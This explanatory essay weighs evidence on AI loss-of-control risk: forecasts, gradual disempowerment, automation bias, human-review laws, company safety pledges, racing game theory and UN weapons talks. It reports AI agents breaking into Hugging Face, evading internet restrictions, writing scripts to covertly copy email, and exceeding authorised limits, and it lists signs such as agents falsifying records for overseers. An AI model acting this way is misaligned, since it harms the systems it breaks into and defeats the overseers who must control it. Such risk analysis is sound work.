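The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all regions, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that the summer's events had combined everything researchers had warned about: AI agents had the wrong goal, were able to act on it, and worked in surroundings that didn't prevent them. He stressed that this had happened outside the laboratory. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and does not predict that control will fail. The panel concludes only that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

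Individual forecasters are less reserved and disagree much more. According to Hindustan Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

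Some of that spread may come from events in the four years between the forecasts. The forecasts also estimate the chance of extinction rather than loss of control. A terrorist could use an obedient AI system to cause extinction, and people could lose control of AI and survive. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Hubinger knows the models far better than the superforecasters do, but people who believe AI is very dangerous are probably more likely to take up safety research.

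Even if the experts agreed on a number, governments would still disagree about what to do. In simple terms, a limit is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of losing control, r is the share of that risk the limit would remove, H is the harm and C is the cost of the limit. AI experts can help with p. Suppose everyone accepted 2%. A supporter of a treaty might expect it to remove a quarter of the risk, bringing it down to 1.5%. An opponent might expect development to move to a less careful country and the risk to rise to 2.2%. That disagreement is about diplomacy and enforcement, on which an AI researcher has no special authority. H and C depend partly on values, such as how much weight to give future generations or the patients who would wait longer for a cure.

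The probability also depends on policy. An expert might say 1% because she expects governments to impose strict limits. Someone who then cites her 1% as a reason not to impose limits has misunderstood the forecast. Few published forecasts include the forecaster's assumptions about regulation.

### Observations that would change the estimate

Several observations would make loss of control look more likely:

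- Agents keep or extend their access after it has stopped being useful for their task.
- Agents falsify records to mislead the people overseeing them, and not only an automated scorer.
- An incident as serious as July's happens in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on.
- Developers retrain a model to remove the behaviour, and it returns in a form that is harder to detect.
- People notice a runaway group of agents promptly, try to stop it, and fail.

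The last would matter most, because in July the main problem was that OpenAI noticed so late.

Contrary evidence would have to come from stronger models. A developer could repeat the impossible tasks with a more capable model, let the agents communicate, and give them a way to report that a task can't be done. If the agents reported that a task was impossible and stopped, the July behaviour would seem to result from badly designed tests. Trajectory Labs' experiment would also be worth repeating without the instruction never to give up.

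Finding the cause in training would help even more. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably remove it. If researchers could switch the behaviour on and off by changing a model's training, they would have much better grounds for expecting to control the next model. So far, OpenAI can't always explain its own cases. In November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but it isn't sure.

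A fall in reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety, since developers might be reporting less or agents hiding more. A series of tests with no unsanctioned actions is better evidence, but it has to be very long. If 1,000 independent runs produce no unsanctioned action, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 unsanctioned actions daily.

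## Whether people hand their decisions over to AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had asked them to do, but AI could also come to dominate human decisions by following instructions, as ministries, banks and employers hand over one task after another. Incident reports would not record this, so the evidence has to come from studies of how people behave when an AI system advises them.

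### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment has roughly five steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, and soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.
2. As AI takes over this work, institutions need people less.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that delegate most.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's position in the others. Citizens without wages pay less tax, for example, and so have less leverage over the state.
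5. By the time most people object, they may no longer have the skills or bargaining power to reverse the process.

Countries that depend on oil revenue give the first step some support. Their governments have less need for their citizens' work, and many are undemocratic. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil, so strong institutions may outlast the economic need for citizens, at least for some decades.

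Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. In the past, groups whose beliefs made their members unproductive or got them killed tended to lose out to other groups. If machines do the productive work, a society could adopt ideas that are very bad for people and still prosper. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical set of notes on the Alignment Forum, calls this one of the original paper's best points.

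### Objections and replies

The same notes accept that people might stop earning wages but point out that some would still own capital, which their AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax whatever AI earned. On this view, people would still be in charge, but the likely result is a small group of very powerful owners and officials, which may not reassure people who own no capital. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power, with AI that is technically aligned, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

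Defenders of the argument reply that property rights and taxes depend on a state willing to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can still live on her wages. But if everyone lives on investments or state payments, a government can ruin people by no longer protecting their investments or making the payments.

The critics also doubt that presidents and chief executives would let themselves be pushed aside. These leaders could ask an honest AI system what was about to happen, and there are few enough of them that they could agree to stop it. One answer is that people can keep a formal position long after they have lost the power that went with it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say over taxes or government spending. But English kings lost much of that power through civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which suggests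 that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight to keep it.

Handing decisions to AI may help the people those decisions affect. If a well-aligned system decides benefit claims more fairly than tired officials do, keeping the officials hurts claimants. But a lot depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned with the ministry may save it money at the claimants' expense, as officials sometimes do now.

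People might also respond better to a gradual problem, because they have time to see it and act, but only if they keep the ability to take decisions back. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had got used to AI, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

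*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that gradual disempowerment scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who feel threatened by a technology organise, vote and sometimes refuse to use it. They have begun to do so with AI, as California's new employment law shows. If a law binds every employer in a market, those who keep people in charge don't lose business to local rivals, though they may still lose it to competitors abroad.

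### How far people already rely on AI

In an OECD survey, 90% of the American managers polled had at least one tool that automates part of management, compared with 79% across Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a figure from the website HR Dive that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to lay off. These figures don't show how often managers follow the software against their own judgement.

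There is better evidence about private decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they would regret. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

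If slightly fewer than one in 1,000 conversations are severe cases, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of them daily. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a developer that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment, so the team had reasons both to understate the problem and to overstate it.

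*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that a person can lose control to an AI system that only gives advice, if the system's influence changes with use and the system is optimising for something other than the person's power. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Researchers can more easily test how persuasive such advice can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they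 had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters. Capping the length of an AI system's explanations might therefore help officials check its recommendations, though participants in this study weren't checking recommendations. They were discussing policy questions without a correct answer, which is different from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

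### Experiments on human reviewers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how much radiologists rely on AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The sample was small, but the drop was large in every experience group.

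A hiring experiment found a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, they did too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with no legal responsibility for the result, so professional recruiters might be more careful.

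Officials don't always defer to software, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a staffing decision about school teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents who claimed childcare benefits.

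In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is awkward for any law that relies on human review, because AI systems keep improving.

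### An illustrative case

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the example model decides 10,000 benefit claims for a ministry and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. An official reviews every decision. She catches 40% of the errors, or 200, but also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, or 190. The number of errors falls from 500 to:

500 − 200 + 190 = 490

The ministry has paid for 10,000 reviews and removed ten errors. In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, review reduces the total only if

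c × e > f × (1 − e)

The same reviewer has very different effects on better and worse models.

| AI errors per 10,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

With the best model, review more than doubles the number of errors. A ministry that looked only at this total would remove the reviewer with good reason, so delegation can spread without anyone being careless.

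But the errors in that total are not equally serious. If some of the 40 she corrects would have led to families losing their homes, and most of the 198 she adds are small overpayments, the review may still be worthwhile. She might also notice that the model rejects nearly everyone from one town, a pattern that a count of individual errors wouldn't show.

### Three laws that put a person in the decision

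Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims or creditworthiness, so that people can effectively oversee them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

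These duties, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest, address the right problem, but the experiments give less reason to expect that they will solve it. Knowing about automation bias doesn't tell a radiologist which suggestion is wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer has to catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently spotted 40% of false matches, together they would stop 64%, but they would stop fewer if the same convincing picture swayed both.

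Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

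The word "solely" in Article 22 is an obvious weakness, since an employer or bank could avoid the rule by having an official approve everything. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 is still likely to help people who contest a decision more than those whose files an official approves in seconds.

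California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the act is narrower than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion.

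Requiring corroboration is better than requiring approval because the reviewer has to look for supporting evidence, such as a personnel file or a witness. But the act also lets the reviewer use the same data that the software used. If a warehouse's sensors wrongly recorded a worker as absent, a manager who checks the sensor log will wrongly confirm the absence. The act also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that this will lead to litigation. In such a case, at least, the employer has to prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system.

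The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review cost $60 of a manager's time, an employer that cared only about money would skip it whenever the chance of a penalty was below 12%. The state can also seek punitive damages, which would raise the cost of skipping a review.

### Why a ceiling on development does little here

Ministries could keep adopting existing AI models under almost any proposed ceiling on training. Even a government that accepted the strictest ceiling could let a computer decide who gets a pension. But a ceiling could slow the handover of harder work, such as drafting laws or running companies, and give officials time to learn where the software fails.

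Contestability, meaning a practical way to challenge a decision, would help more directly. In the example with 500 errors among 10,000 claims, the ministry could review only appeals. If half of the people with a wrong decision appealed, along with 5% of those with a correct one, there would be 725 cases. The 500 hours needed to review every claim for three minutes would then allow 41 minutes per appeal. If the official used that time to catch 80% of the errors she reviewed, and wrongly overrode 2% of the correct decisions, she would correct 200 errors and add about ten. That would leave roughly 310 errors instead of 490.

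This depends on people knowing that they can appeal and having the energy to do it. Someone who is ill or can't read the letter may not appeal, and people who are paid too much have little reason to. The ministry would still need to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

A legislature can also reserve some decisions for people regardless of error rates. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Countries are discussing a similar rule for the use of weapons. Reserving decisions for people can reduce accuracy, as the third row of the table shows, so it makes most sense where people want someone to be answerable, as with a prison sentence or the removal of a child from its parents.

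Both measures fail if the reviewers are overworked or out of practice. Regulators could set a maximum caseload and require staff to decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, to keep up their skills. They could also slip known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports already do by showing images of fake weapons on baggage scanner screens. If a ministry's reviewers caught only 5% of the planted errors, that would strongly suggest that people weren't overseeing its software.

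Addressing the loss of wages and bargaining power in the second step of the argument would take changes to taxation and ownership rather than better review. Governments first need to know how fast the loss is happening. California will start collecting some of this information in January 2027, when employers will have to state in mass-layoff notices how many jobs they are replacing with AI or other automation and which tasks it will take over. The state will publish summaries.

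## Whether company promises work without law

Much of frontier developers' safety work is based on their own promises. Opponents of international limits think these promises, backed by existing law, are enough for now. Supporters of limits expect companies to drop them as soon as they become expensive. Since 2023, companies have kept many of their promises to test models and publish information, but the largest American developers have weakened their promises to stop development.

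### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also trains large models, isn't among them.

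The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep the model from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
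3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that no customer has seen. But the Accord sets no level of ability at which training must stop.

The wording is also weak. The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares this wording with that of CFIUS agreements, which must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The negotiator says that any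 government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody could ever prove a breach.

That reading is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. That is a promise, but it sets no deadline and no standard for how good the controls must be.

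The Accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks the promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. Some breaches might still violate consumer law or California's SB 53.

Some deadlines came later. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. These dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company without an auditor in January will have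 missed its deadline. It will be harder to find out what the auditor saw, because under the fourth layer the reports go to the board and not to the public.

Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops. If Congress did that, the Accord could prove a useful first draft of the legislation.

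### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House obtained a longer list of promises from seven companies in July 2023, from eight more that September, and from Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to share information about dangers, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

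The first seven companies' commitments cover only new models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the next eight companies' commitments cover only new models more powerful than the company's own best model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

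In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. One of the sixteen, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was Chinese. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what they do.

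| Promise | Companies | Main content | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16, including Apple from 2024 | Testing, security, labelling and public reporting | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first | Risk thresholds and a published framework | Yes, if the company can't keep risks below its own thresholds |
| China, December 2024 | 17 | Safety teams, testing and data security | None |
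| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

None of the four has a penalty. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by having outsiders audit the company's controls as well as its models, but it contains nothing like the Seoul promise to stop.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

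The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Labelling had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for it.

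Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators. A zero doesn't mean that a company's weights are easy to steal, because some of the eleven largely don't develop models and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

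So the study measures what companies disclosed more than what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should give the public a way to check them. It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI would probably have tested its models and published the results anyway, and there is no comparable group of companies that refused to sign.

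### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping control of very capable systems. Six companies got an F in that area, and none did better than a D+.

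The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement calling for the ban. This is a fair objection to the index but a small one, because the statement is one of ten indicators in one of six areas and, with equal weights, would count for a sixtieth of the overall score. The institute's choice of reviewers probably matters more. At least one, David Krueger, had initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result.

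The evidence was also uneven. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral publishes its models' weights, which makes some safeguards impossible to enforce after release, but one could argue that this is a reason for a low safety grade.

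The index and the study of the 2023 commitments measure different things, so OpenAI can keep 83% of its promises and still get a mediocre grade if the promises were easy to keep.

Some of the index's findings don't depend on anyone's grading. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, as companies promised in Seoul. Z.ai had not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline it had accepted. Mistral also signed in Seoul, and the index still recommends that it publish a full framework. A company can apparently miss the simplest part of the Seoul commitments with no consequence worse than a bad grade from a campaign group.

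### Pledges to pause and actual pauses

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

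A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones end up with the most capable models. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The main difference is that by 2026 its models were much closer to the point where the pledge might have required the company to stop.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The institute also reports that several companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

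Yet companies did pause some training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

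OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. This time the pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do.

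Opponents of limits can fairly point out that no law required any of this. Shelving a flagship model is expensive, especially when competitors keep releasing theirs. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after deleting its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can hold back without having pledged to.

Supporters of limits can answer that the companies acted after their agents had broken into other people's systems, and that each company decided for itself how much to stop and for how long. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. A company in that position also has to consider lawyers, customers and investigators, so existing liability may explain the pauses better than good intentions do. OpenAI can also still use GPT-6.1 Astra internally, unless it restricts its own staff.

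### Racing as a two-company game

A simple example shows why companies that say they fear an uncontrolled race might keep racing. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or hold back until their own safeguards are ready. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

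If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing gives A one more point whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

A promise doesn't change any number in the table. A's chief executive may have promised sincerely, but keeping the promise would still leave A one point worse off.

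Now suppose a law imposes a certain penalty of 2 on any company that races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 0 by racing. Each company now does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

The penalty doesn't have to be certain, but it has to outweigh the one point a company gains by racing. If q is the chance of paying the penalty and F is its size, holding back is better when

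q × F > 1

A penalty of 2 points deters a company from racing only if the company expects to pay it more than half the time. If a point were worth $1 billion, New York's maximum fine of $3 million would be worth 0.003 points, too little to deter a company. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company with $40 billion in revenue $1.2 billion, or 1.2 points, which would be enough if the chance of paying it were above about 83%. Neither law punishes racing, so these figures only suggest how large a penalty would need to be.

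The penalty could also come from customers and staff. If a company that broke its word lost enough of them to set it back more than a point, promises would work without law. This is probably the best case for relying on promises. Repeating the choice every year can help too. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, then races forever. By racing, A gains one point this year and loses one point in every later year. Holding back is worth it if A values each year at least half as much as the year before. But B has to notice that A is racing, which is difficult when A trains its models in secret. And if the first company to build superintelligence wins permanently, there are no later years in which to punish it.

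### If racing harms the racers

The first table assumes that a company benefits from racing if it is the only one doing so. Many people who run these companies say they fear a disaster that would hurt everyone, including themselves. Suppose that if either company races, the added danger lowers both companies' scores by 2 points.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
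| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. If B races, the danger exists anyway, and A does better by racing, since it gets 0 instead of −1. Each company does best by matching the other, so the outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race.

The outcome then depends on trust. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A expects 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, from holding back, and 2p from racing. Holding back is better if 4p − 1 > 2p, or when p is above one half. A company can sincerely fear the race and still join it because it thinks its competitor probably will.

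A promise is worth more in this game, because a company that trusts its competitor has no reason to break its own word. But a promise still doesn't prove that a company will hold back. Even if B secretly plans to race, it gets 2 instead of 0 when A holds back, so B would make the same promise whether or not it meant it. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could help if each company believed what the other's evaluators reported.

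Whether a company has reason to hold back also depends on who would be harmed. If the harm falls only on the company that races, it works like the penalty in the second table, and the company should hold back regardless of its competitors. That fits the pauses of 2026 quite well. When OpenAI's agents break into someone's servers, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and investigations, so it had reason to pause regardless of what Anthropic did. A catastrophe would hurt everyone no matter who caused it, and companies have attached conditions to their offers to pause for that kind of risk. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could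 verify. Neither company had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Even companies that trusted each other might need a government's help, because competition law can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Two American companies could perhaps get legal permission for such an agreement, but they would still have to worry about a third company in a country where neither the permission nor any penalty applies.

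## Whether states can agree on limits and verify them

A limit that reached every serious developer would need an agreement between states and a way to check compliance. In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons but appointed no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Frontier AI is roughly the reverse case, because very large training runs are hard to hide but states have not agreed to limit them.

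### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running test of whether states will accept binding rules on AI is the talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular dangers such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks don't cover the training of frontier models, so they would apply to the example model only if an army connected it to a weapon.

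The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Military powers had good reason to join because nobody could outvote them. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state can block a rule that it would never have had to follow. The last new kind of weapon the parties banned was the blinding laser, in 1995, though they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. The Guardian's claim that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), is therefore slightly too harsh.

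UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states voting in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to A News. The United States and Russia had already weakened a draft in September, when their delegations spent about 15 hours editing it in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (roughly "Russia did not lift its objections").

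The decisive conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia's immediate objection to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, pushed delegates into informal sessions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it within a year, while the United States proposed five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states have agreed on treaties in 15 months.

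*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold works for a fund that supports a treaty, but his account of the wording is the most detailed available.

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument" |
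| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Agree an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
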